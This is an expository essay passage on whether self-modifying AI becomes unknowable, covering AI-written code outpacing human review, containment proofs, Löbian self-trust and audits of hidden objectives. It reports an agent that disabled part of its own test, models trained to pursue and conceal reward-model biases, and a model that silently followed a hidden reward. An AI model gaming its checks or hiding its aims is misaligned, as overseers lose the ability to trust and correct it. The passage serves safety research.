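These experiments produced hundreds of versions at most, and small teams could look through the interesting ones. AI companies face many more changes, because their models now write much of the software used to build the next models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own work in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the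 typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The line count is still useful for assessing opacity, since anyone trying to understand the code has to read the lines whether or not they are valuable. The figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

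An automated reviewer, also a version of Claude, now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. That is a real gain, since existing checks had missed all of these bugs, but about two-thirds would still have reached users. A model reviewing code written by a similar model may also miss the same bugs its author did. The comparison with past incidents could not reveal this problem if people wrote most of the code behind those incidents.

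Anthropic expects engineers to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it instead. It cites Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. Anthropic says human code review has already become "a new bottleneck".

Whether any of this is recursive self-improvement is open to dispute, and Anthropic writes that it is "not there yet". Under Pu and colleagues' definition, a system must revise its inductive bias on its own, and must also revise and reuse the procedure it uses to make those revisions, though people may still approve the changes. At Anthropic, people also choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, so a sceptic can say that Claude is a fast assistant in a process that people run.

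Anthropic replies to this objection that most progress in AI comes from small steps, such as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It also offers some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when a researcher was about to pursue an unproductive approach and asked its models for a better next step. Another Claude model judged the answers, and in April 2026 it preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 others, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The sceptic therefore has a good case for now. But code can still become harder to keep up with if it arrives faster than people can read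 it, whoever chose the project.

### How much people can still read

Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines of code a day, and colleagues read all of them. With AI tools, the team now produces 8,000 lines a day, but the colleagues still have time to read only 1,000, so seven eighths of the new code goes unread.

This is an illustration and not an estimate for Anthropic. It assumes that people used to read everything, that they read no faster than before, that each line takes the same time, and that nobody moves from writing to reviewing. The last assumption is doubtful, because engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it. A more general version of the sum allows for this:

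share read now = share read before × (growth in reading capacity ÷ growth in output)

If reading capacity doubled while output grew eightfold, people would read a quarter of the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer, where a pull request is a package of changes that a developer submits for others to review. It reached the target in the tenth month. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and by the end of that period the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

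The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

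If each reviewer had handled the same number of pull requests as before, the share receiving any human review would have been 89% × (1.5 ÷ 3.1), or about 43%. The actual share was 68%, so each reviewer must have handled more. For reviews with a written comment, the same calculation gives about 19%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues found. They also report that the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

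So at this company the assumption of fixed capacity was wrong for approvals but nearly right for reviews with written comments. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully, and the records cannot show whether that happened. But the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which makes it less likely that reviewers were reading twice as many with the same care.

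Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that such measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. The measures also don't show whether anyone understands the code, since a program can run for years without a fault even if nobody can explain it any more.

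The company was unusually keen on AI and let its engineers spend without limit on it, so the shift may be slower elsewhere. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Such code can be opaque even if every line is clear, because nobody has read it. This opacity is not unknowability as defined here, since a company could hire more reviewers or slow down.

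A team that can read only one eighth of its new code can choose which eighth to read. Pu and colleagues' framework suggests starting with changes to the update procedure and the tests, because a few lines there can affect thousands of later changes. But a person or program has to sort the changes first, and either could easily have labeled the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers as formatting.

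## Whether self-modifying software must become unknowable

Barrat's fifth claim is that unknowability might be unavoidable in self-aware, self-improving software. A company can hire more reviewers to catch up on unread code, but no amount of reviewing would remove this kind of opacity. The best support for the claim would be a mathematical proof, and a famous theorem in computer science looks like one.

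### Rice's theorem

The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no program can solve this problem in every case. If a program called *halts* always gave the right answer, a programmer could write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses *halts* to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The second program then does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so *halts* cannot exist.

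Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. A semantic property concerns a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever prints a 7. Whether the program's text contains a 7 is not a semantic property, and a simple text search can check it. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether that program has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

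The proof turns a perfect checker for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Take the property of computing squares. To find out whether program *a* stops on input *i*, write a new program *t* that does the following with any number *n*:

1. Run *a* on *i* and ignore the result.
2. Return n × n.

If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* reaches the second step and computes squares. If *a* runs for ever, *t* never returns anything. A perfect checker for squaring could therefore determine whether *a* stops on *i*. No program can do that for every *a* and *i*, so there is no perfect checker. The same construction works for other properties, with a suitable program in place of the squaring step. If a program that runs for ever already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

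Harmlessness is also a semantic property, so no program can correctly sort all possible programs into harmless and harmful ones. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program, and doesn't imply that any particular program's behavior is impossible to prove. For example, it's easy to see that a program consisting only of "return n × n" computes squares.

A checker that may answer "don't know" can also be reliable without being perfect. The compilers for many programming languages already work this way. They reject any program in which they cannot rule out certain errors, such as adding a number to a name, so they also reject some programs that would have run well. The programmer then rewrites the code in a form that the compiler can check. People could also accept only programs that come with a proof of good behaviour, because checking a finished proof is a mechanical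 job that always ends. Either policy excludes some safe programs, but neither conflicts with Rice's theorem.

The theorem also gives no special reason to worry about software that modifies itself. A programmer can convert a self-modifying program into one whose code never changes by writing an interpreter, a fixed program that reads the changeable code as data and runs it. Anything undecidable about self-modifying programs is therefore also undecidable about ordinary ones.

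Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory and no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so an inspector could in principle wait and see which happens. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so the wait could be impossibly long. This practical difficulty matters because unknowability, as defined here, depends on what inspection is feasible. How serious the difficulty is depends on the program, and Rice's theorem cannot be used to determine that.

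### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies the same kind of proof to an AI far more intelligent than any person. The paper calls a machine containable if a control strategy can stop it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and let it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a program, Harm(R, D), that decides whether the machine's program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world.

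To show that Harm cannot exist, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then harms people if T stops. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a perfect Harm would solve the halting problem. They then assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and can take at least one harmful action, and conclude that containment is incomputable.

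The proof about Harm is sound, but its definition of "containable" is strict, requiring the controller to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocked the machine whenever there was any doubt would keep people safe but fail this definition. It might make the machine useless, and Alfonseca and colleagues regard complete isolation as giving up enormous benefits, but the machine would still be contained in the ordinary sense.

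The proof even relies on programs that people know are safe while knowing almost nothing else about them. If running T could hurt somebody, HaltHarm might do harm even when T never stopped. Alfonseca and colleagues rule this out because T has no contact with the external world. They can therefore be certain that T is harmless whatever T is, even if nobody ever finds out whether it stops. This certainty depends on T's isolation, which people can check without reading T.

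Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the problem to programs that people can formally verify, but reject the idea. They write that verification techniques suit only highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would use a fully general programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The language is a weak reason, because people can write programs that are easy to verify in a general language too. The sensors and the input are a much better reason, because a proof that a machine will do no harm needs an exact definition of harm and a mathematical description of everything the machine might affect. Nobody has either, and a solution to the halting problem would not provide them.

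Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. When they wrote, the best known machine with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and experts believed but could not prove that about 40 others would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that covers every five-state machine and confirms the record. There is still no general method, but people settled all of these cases with arguments tailored to them. The proof does not make larger machines easy to analyze. The record six-state machine that Alfonseca and colleagues mention writes more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols, and AI programs are far more complicated than that machine.

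Alfonseca and colleagues also admit that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. Nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. The paper says only that it is "not obvious" whether the same practical safety would extend to a superintelligence, which is a reasonable claim but a much weaker one than its title makes.

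### Predicting a smarter agent

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues, without relying on the halting problem, that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that if a person could predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

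The argument works only if she has to predict every decision by her own reasoning. An assistant who isn't clever could give an exact copy of the machine the same inputs and read off its decisions, though running the copy might be as dangerous as running the original. A person may also predict some decisions and miss others. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. In his survey of earlier writers, he quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that people can exclude futures that would break the laws of physics. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted in outline even though nobody can predict them in detail without running them.

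One of his examples is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers could predict only that it would try to win, not which move it would make at each turn. If they could have worked out its moves themselves, they could have beaten Kasparov without a computer. Similarly, someone playing a modern chess engine may be surprised by every move and still expect to lose.

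So a program's makers can know the result without knowing the steps. A chess engine's makers know that it aims to win, because they set it up to look for winning positions, and they know how strong it is from its results against other players. They need to know both, since Deep Blue had the same aim in 1996, when it lost its first match against Kasparov.

Programmers can guarantee some things about a chess engine's moves without being able to foresee them. Suppose a short piece of code lists the legal moves, and the engine must choose from that list. A programmer who has verified that code knows the engine will never move a rook diagonally, however opaque the part that chooses the move.

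Outside chess, this reply is much less reassuring. The rules of chess define victory exactly and confine the engine to 64 squares, so it cannot hurt anyone on the way to winning. Yampolskiy writes that in the real world infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state, and that most of them are undesirable and unsafe. A prediction that a system will reach its goal is therefore comforting only if people would accept any route it might take, and if the goal is slightly wrong, the prediction is a reason to worry. A system that rewrites itself may also change its goal, in which case knowing the old one no longer helps.

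A smarter system may also use facts that people do not know. Yampolskiy takes the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" from work connected with MIRI. The term describes an agent that can win with strategies that people could not have recognised in advance as successful. For example, a tenth-century army could not have prepared for an air raid, even though both the soldiers and the pilots were human.

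Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. The list of legal moves shows why this impossibility does not follow. A proof can cover every action open to a system even when no one knows which action it will choose. His argument leaves open the separate question of whether anyone can write such a list for a system that acts in the world.

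He also discusses Vinge's Principle, which applies when an agent designs another agent or rewrites its own code. The designer has to approve the new version without knowing exactly what it will do. The designer could base this approval on a proof, if some proofs still hold after the code has changed.

### Proofs about code that changes

Most methods of proving programs correct assume that the code stays the same while it runs. They show that if one condition holds before an instruction, another will hold after it, then link these steps from the start of the program to the end. That chain can break if an instruction can overwrite the next one. In *Certified self-modifying code*, Cai, Shao and Vaynberg (2007) dropped the assumption and treated code as ordinary data in memory, so a condition can describe the code itself as well as the numbers it works on.

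A very small program shows how this helps. It starts with a total of 0 and repeats two lines for ever:

1. Add 1 to the total.
2. Increase the number in line 1 by 2.

Line 1 changes from "add 1" to "add 3" and then to "add 5", so no two rounds use the same code. The total goes 1, 4, 9, 16. We can prove that it is always a square by showing that after k rounds the total is k² and line 1 reads "add 2k + 1". This is true at the start, when k is 0. If it is true after k rounds, the next round makes the total k² + 2k + 1, or (k + 1)². It also changes line 1 to "add 2k + 3", which is the same as "add 2(k + 1) + 1". The condition therefore holds after every round, provided the computer has room for the numbers.

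Cai and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove their rules of reasoning sound. They then certified a series of realistic self-modifying programs, all of which run on standard processors or a simulator. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, proved the correctness of a compiler that generates code while a program runs. His model of the processor includes the instruction cache, where an old copy of an instruction may remain after the program overwrites the original.

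So it is possible to prove things about some programs that change their own code. But the programmers in these cases knew the rule that would produce the new code. The program above can only change one number, whereas Omohundro worried about programs that think up their own changes.

The Gödel machine, the theoretical design that inspired the Darwin Gödel Machine's name, is meant for changes that nobody has foreseen. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it a problem solver, which deals with the world, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what people know about its environment, and a utility function, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The axioms are detailed enough to specify, for example, that the number identifying the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.

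The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would give higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher. The proof has to account for the possibility that the machine might find something better if it left its code alone and kept searching. Schmidhuber can therefore show that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources, and that it does not give up a better rewrite for a quick gain.

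Someone watching a Gödel machine could know that every version was better than the last by the standard in its axioms without understanding how any of them worked. Schmidhuber's theorem does not require the new code to be readable.

Schmidhuber also sets out the Gödel machine's limits. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must pass over some helpful rewrites. It must also pass over those whose proofs it cannot find with the time and memory available. Schmidhuber remarks that if there is no proof of a rewrite's usefulness, people cannot do much either. This is doubtful, since engineers routinely use tests to improve software without such proofs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is obtaining a suitable model and proof for a complex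 learner. If the utility function leaves out something that people care about, a provably useful rewrite may sacrifice it.

### The Löbian obstacle

Another problem arises when a rewrite replaces the searcher itself. The old searcher has to approve the new one without predicting what rewrites it will make, so it needs a general reason to accept the new searcher's proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s.

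Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, let T ⊢ P mean that T proves the statement P, and let □P be the arithmetical statement that T proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

The statement □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if T can prove P itself. So if T could prove □P → P for every P, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

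The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. Gödel's methods guarantee that there is such a sentence. If T proves □P → P, then T also proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → P), because L implies □L → P.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), because T can draw conclusions about what follows from its own theorems.
3. □L → □□L, because T can confirm any proof that it contains.
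4. □L → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the assumption □P → P.
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L.
7. □L, because lines 1 to 6 amount to a proof of L.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

Now take an agent that performs an action b only if T proves S(b), the statement that b is safe. It considers building a successor with the same T and the same rule. The agent can show that whenever the successor performs b, T will have proved S(b), which is written □S(b). But to approve the successor it needs S(b) itself, so it needs □S(b) → S(b) for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, which a smarter successor was supposed to make unnecessary.

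None of this makes the successor unsafe. A mathematician may be confident, and right, that T proves only true statements, but the agent cannot justify that confidence using T.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a formal system T if the agent itself uses a stronger system, T₁, which is T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. But an agent that starts with ten layers of such assumptions loses one in each generation, so it can approve only a limited line of ever weaker successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff report technical methods that avoid the Löbian obstacle, but describe the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed.

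People can also avoid the obstacle by keeping a fixed proof checker outside the system. It can check each successor's proofs one at a time, so nobody has to use T to prove a general statement about T's reliability. However, the system can then never improve its own checker.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to do without certainty. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self. They sketch results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would be in.

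Demski and colleagues' simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, covering every possible situation, in a single calculation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it is built. They find this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could plan for everything at once, and because the agent never has to trust a decision it has not already worked out.

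An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but its choices can work against each other. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and then must press one again. It receives $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it should also choose red, although green twice would pay double. Such an agent might want to modify itself so that its choices fit together. Demski and colleagues can prove that it won't want to only by assuming that such conflicts don't arise. They concede that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, and they then try other assumptions.

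*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of undated research notes, examines one of those assumptions. If the agent is slightly wrong about its own future choices, the error carries over into the final result without growing, but it remains an obstacle unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Demski and colleagues say that theorems of this kind are still a long way from giving significant practical advice.

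### Tests in place of proofs

Developers of working systems mostly rely on tests. The obvious rule is to keep a change if it scores higher than the current version on a sample of tasks, but a useless change can score higher by luck, and over many rounds some will. Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens in a simulation where they knew the true effect of every change. The system was adjusting a method of numerical integration, and each change was tested on eight sampled problems. At one of the two accuracy levels they tried, the simple rule accepted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

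The Statistical Gödel Machine, like Schmidhuber's original, requires a justification for each change, but it accepts a statistical certificate in place of a proof. The system can search for candidates by any method. It then freezes one and compares it with the current version on fresh data, using a procedure that resembles betting. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes part of her money on each task, winning if the candidate does better than the current version and losing if it does worse. If the candidate is no better on average, she cannot expect to make a profit, and her chance of ever reaching £40 is at most 1 in 40. Reaching £40 is therefore good evidence that the candidate is better.

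A threshold of £40 would not be enough for every test, because a long series of useless candidates would eventually produce a lucky one. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total budget for error, δ. In one of their schedules, the kth test may use up

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

of it. These amounts never add up to more than δ, however long the system runs. If δ is 5%, the first test may use 2.5%, which corresponds to the £40 threshold. The tenth may use only about 0.045%, and its threshold is £2,200. A gambler who stakes half her money each time and always wins would need 10 wins in the first test and 19 in the tenth. In return, the chance that the system will ever accept a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

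This guarantee holds only if the system cannot alter the evaluator, its access to the test data or the record of the error budget. Wu and colleagues call these parts a protected verification layer, and any change to them needs a separate argument. Such a layer would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled part of its own test. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to approve a replacement for its own checker.

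The method can be very cautious in practice. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared acceptance rules on agents that modified their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' method accepted just three changes between them in all the runs. Gao and colleagues' own rule, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of bad changes among those it accepts, so an occasional mistake is tolerable. These are averages over three benchmarks and two language models:

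| Acceptance rule | Share of accepted changes that were not improvements | Share of genuine improvements accepted | Final gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE, which limits errors in each round separately | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better of two versions | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

TRUST had the largest average gain, but the simple rule was only about one point behind, even though nearly half the changes it accepted were no improvement. The simple rule also accepted far more of the good changes than TRUST did. However, its largest drop in performance averaged about five points, compared with less than 0.05 for TRUST. A developer who only wants a high score might not mind such drops, but they matter more where a single bad change could do lasting damage.

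The guarantee Gao and colleagues proved is also much weaker than the results they measured. With the settings in their experiment, the theorem guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower performance by ten percentage points or more. Smaller losses do not count, so five accepted changes could each lower performance by nine points without violating the guarantee. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research on medical prediction software, where this gradual decline is known as "bio-creep". It did not happen in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

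All these certificates concern average scores on particular kinds of task. An agent might get steadily better at programming and steadily worse at something no test measures, and still pass. But nobody has to understand the agent to run the tests, so this method can still be used when the code or weights are too complicated to read.

### Learners that outgrow their source code

Another argument for Barrat's claim does not depend on undecidability or superhuman intelligence. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an online essay that its author calls intuitive speculation, grants that somebody might write a fairly short program for intelligence. But this program would learn and modify itself, and the author expects that it would end up looking like noise.

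A commenter on the essay asks whether the source code of an intelligent system contains the fact that tyres are usually black. If it contains that and everything else the system needs to know, the code will be far too long and complicated to follow. If it doesn't, the code must define an algorithm that can learn such facts. That algorithm may be simple and clear, but so was the one behind GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and GPT-3 was still not easy to understand.

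The essay also cites AI researcher Shane Legg's theorem that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces it, so no short program can predict everything well.

This is good evidence that a capable learner will be complicated, but something can be complicated without being opaque. Nobody can keep a whole encyclopedia in mind, yet a reader can look up tyres and understand the entry. The essay's author replies that knowledge is a form of compression, and that a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise because it has no pattern left to exploit. That is true, but no program can perfectly compress every file, and engineers can often shrink trained networks with little loss of performance. Real learners therefore still have patterns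 for people to find.

The problem of new concepts is harder. Suppose a system predicts breakdowns by sorting a machine's vibrations into classes that no engineer has named. An engineer could learn to recognise one of these classes by studying examples, as a medical student learns to see tumours in scans. But if there were ten thousand classes and the system revised them every night, she would have to choose which to study, and some of what she learned would soon be out of date.

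Some opacity of this kind is probably unavoidable in any system that learns much more than its users have time to learn from it. It affects networks whose weights no longer change as well as systems that modify themselves, although self-modification makes it harder for users to catch up. This supports a modest version of Barrat's claim, that at any given time there will always be some part of a capable learner that people don't understand. It does not show that any part is impossible to understand, or that people will have missed the part they need to know about.

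### Guaranteeing one property

Another comment under the essay describes a guarantee that people could give while knowing little about the system. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for five pounds and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of his telling the truth seems to justify paying. The commenter says that an AI with tightly bounded probabilities cannot fall for this, and that people could know so without knowing what else it believes. But this design avoids only one kind of failure, and the commenter adds that a safe system has to avoid every kind.

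For some purposes, one guarantee is enough. Lift passengers do not need to understand the software that decides which floor to visit next if a separate brake will stop the lift from falling. The brake's designer has to know how heavy the lift can be and how fast it can fall, but the software can be completely opaque.

A single property is harder to rely on when a system can modify itself. Demski and colleagues point out that a desirable property is generally unlikely to persist by itself. Any argument that it will persist depends on other properties of the system, which must persist too. If the lift's software could also adjust the brake, the passengers' safety would depend on what adjustments it might make, and the designer would need to know much more about the software. She would still not need to know everything. Demski and colleagues, for example, leave hardware details out of their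 own arguments, as long as the hardware runs the software faithfully.

In both examples, the designers can say exactly what must not happen. But friendliness covers everything a system might do to people, and nobody has yet defined it precisely enough to prove that a rewrite would preserve it.

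## How far interpretability can reduce the opacity

Even if nobody can prove that a rewrite preserves friendliness, people can look inside the new version for signs that something has gone wrong. Interpretability research explains a trained network's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Engineers can already inspect every number in a network, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean and check that the interpretation is right.

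### From numbers to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers can record activations easily and exactly, but the record shows only which numbers the model computed on that text.

Researchers then try to break the activation down into features, patterns that correspond to something a person can name. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from as few of them as it can. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary contains the features "dogs" (1, 0), "French" (0, 1) and "contracts" (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 × dogs + 4 × French, but it also equals 5 × contracts. The autoencoder will use contracts, because that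 takes one feature instead of two. If the text was a French article about dogs, this result is wrong. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so exact matches like this are much rarer, but the preference for few features is still an assumption.

A person or another language model labels each of the autoencoder's features by looking at the texts where the feature is strongest and guessing what they have in common. So a feature labelled "contracts" might actually respond to any formal document.

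Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces sentences in place of labels. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short text, and another copy turns the text back into an activation. Training adjusts both copies to make the average of this error small:

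‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the text, and R(V(h)) is the activation rebuilt from that text. If the text contained no information about the activation, the second copy could not use it to rebuild the activation. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The formula does not require the explanatory text to be true, and some of it is false. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations are more often right about general themes than about details, and that a claim is more reliable if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

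A stronger test is to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, ending in "grab it". The explanation of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the original activation. When the change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house" instead, although only about half the attempts worked and some of the lines were odd.

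Another experiment answers the objection that adding anything about mice might make a model write "mouse". The researchers asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and altered the activation to match, odd answers became more common, and a random change had less effect. The result is fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt alter the model's answers, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

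Altering a model's activations can be misleading even when it produces the predicted behaviour. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that the alteration can bring normally inactive paths into use, so the model may produce the behaviour by a route it does not ordinarily take. It is also hard to interpret a failure to produce the predicted behaviour, since some models recover from the alteration and carry on with the task.

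### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden aim in a language model (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed only that the model favored chocolate in recipes would not have found the aim.

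Four teams investigated a model without knowing what aim it was hiding, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One method the study introduced was to make the model write the user's next message, because it had been trained to conceal the aim only in its own replies. Interpretability tools have also helped in this kind of audit, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they worked by leading the auditor back to the training documents.

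An auditor who cannot see the training data cannot use that route, and a real hidden aim might not come from any particular document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave AI auditors the same kind of target but withheld its training data. To succeed, an auditor had to show that the target had learned that its odd preferences were known faults of reward models. Auditors that could read natural-language explanations of the activations succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations across the answer, and found one that described the habit as a known reward-model bias.

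This is a real advance, but the success rate is low. If ten runs were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time. But in a real audit, the auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports was correct. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Explanations from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not the aim behind them. When auditors could search the early training documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the explanations gave them no further help. An organisation that keeps good training records may therefore learn more from searching them than from examining activations.

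AuditBench repeats the exercise on 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and was also trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questions the model using various tools and then makes ten guesses. The run counts as a success if any guess is right.

| Tools given to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
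| Conversation, and a helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and a change to the activations meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not examine the model's internals. On the easiest type of target to audit, the five tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Altering the models to make them honest did harm because they often produced false confessions, which the investigator wasted time pursuing. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the tools that used a helper model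 each reached 15.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. They may also be harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained the models to resist discovery. For now, an audit can provide useful evidence of a hidden aim, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model has none.

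### What a model represents but does not write

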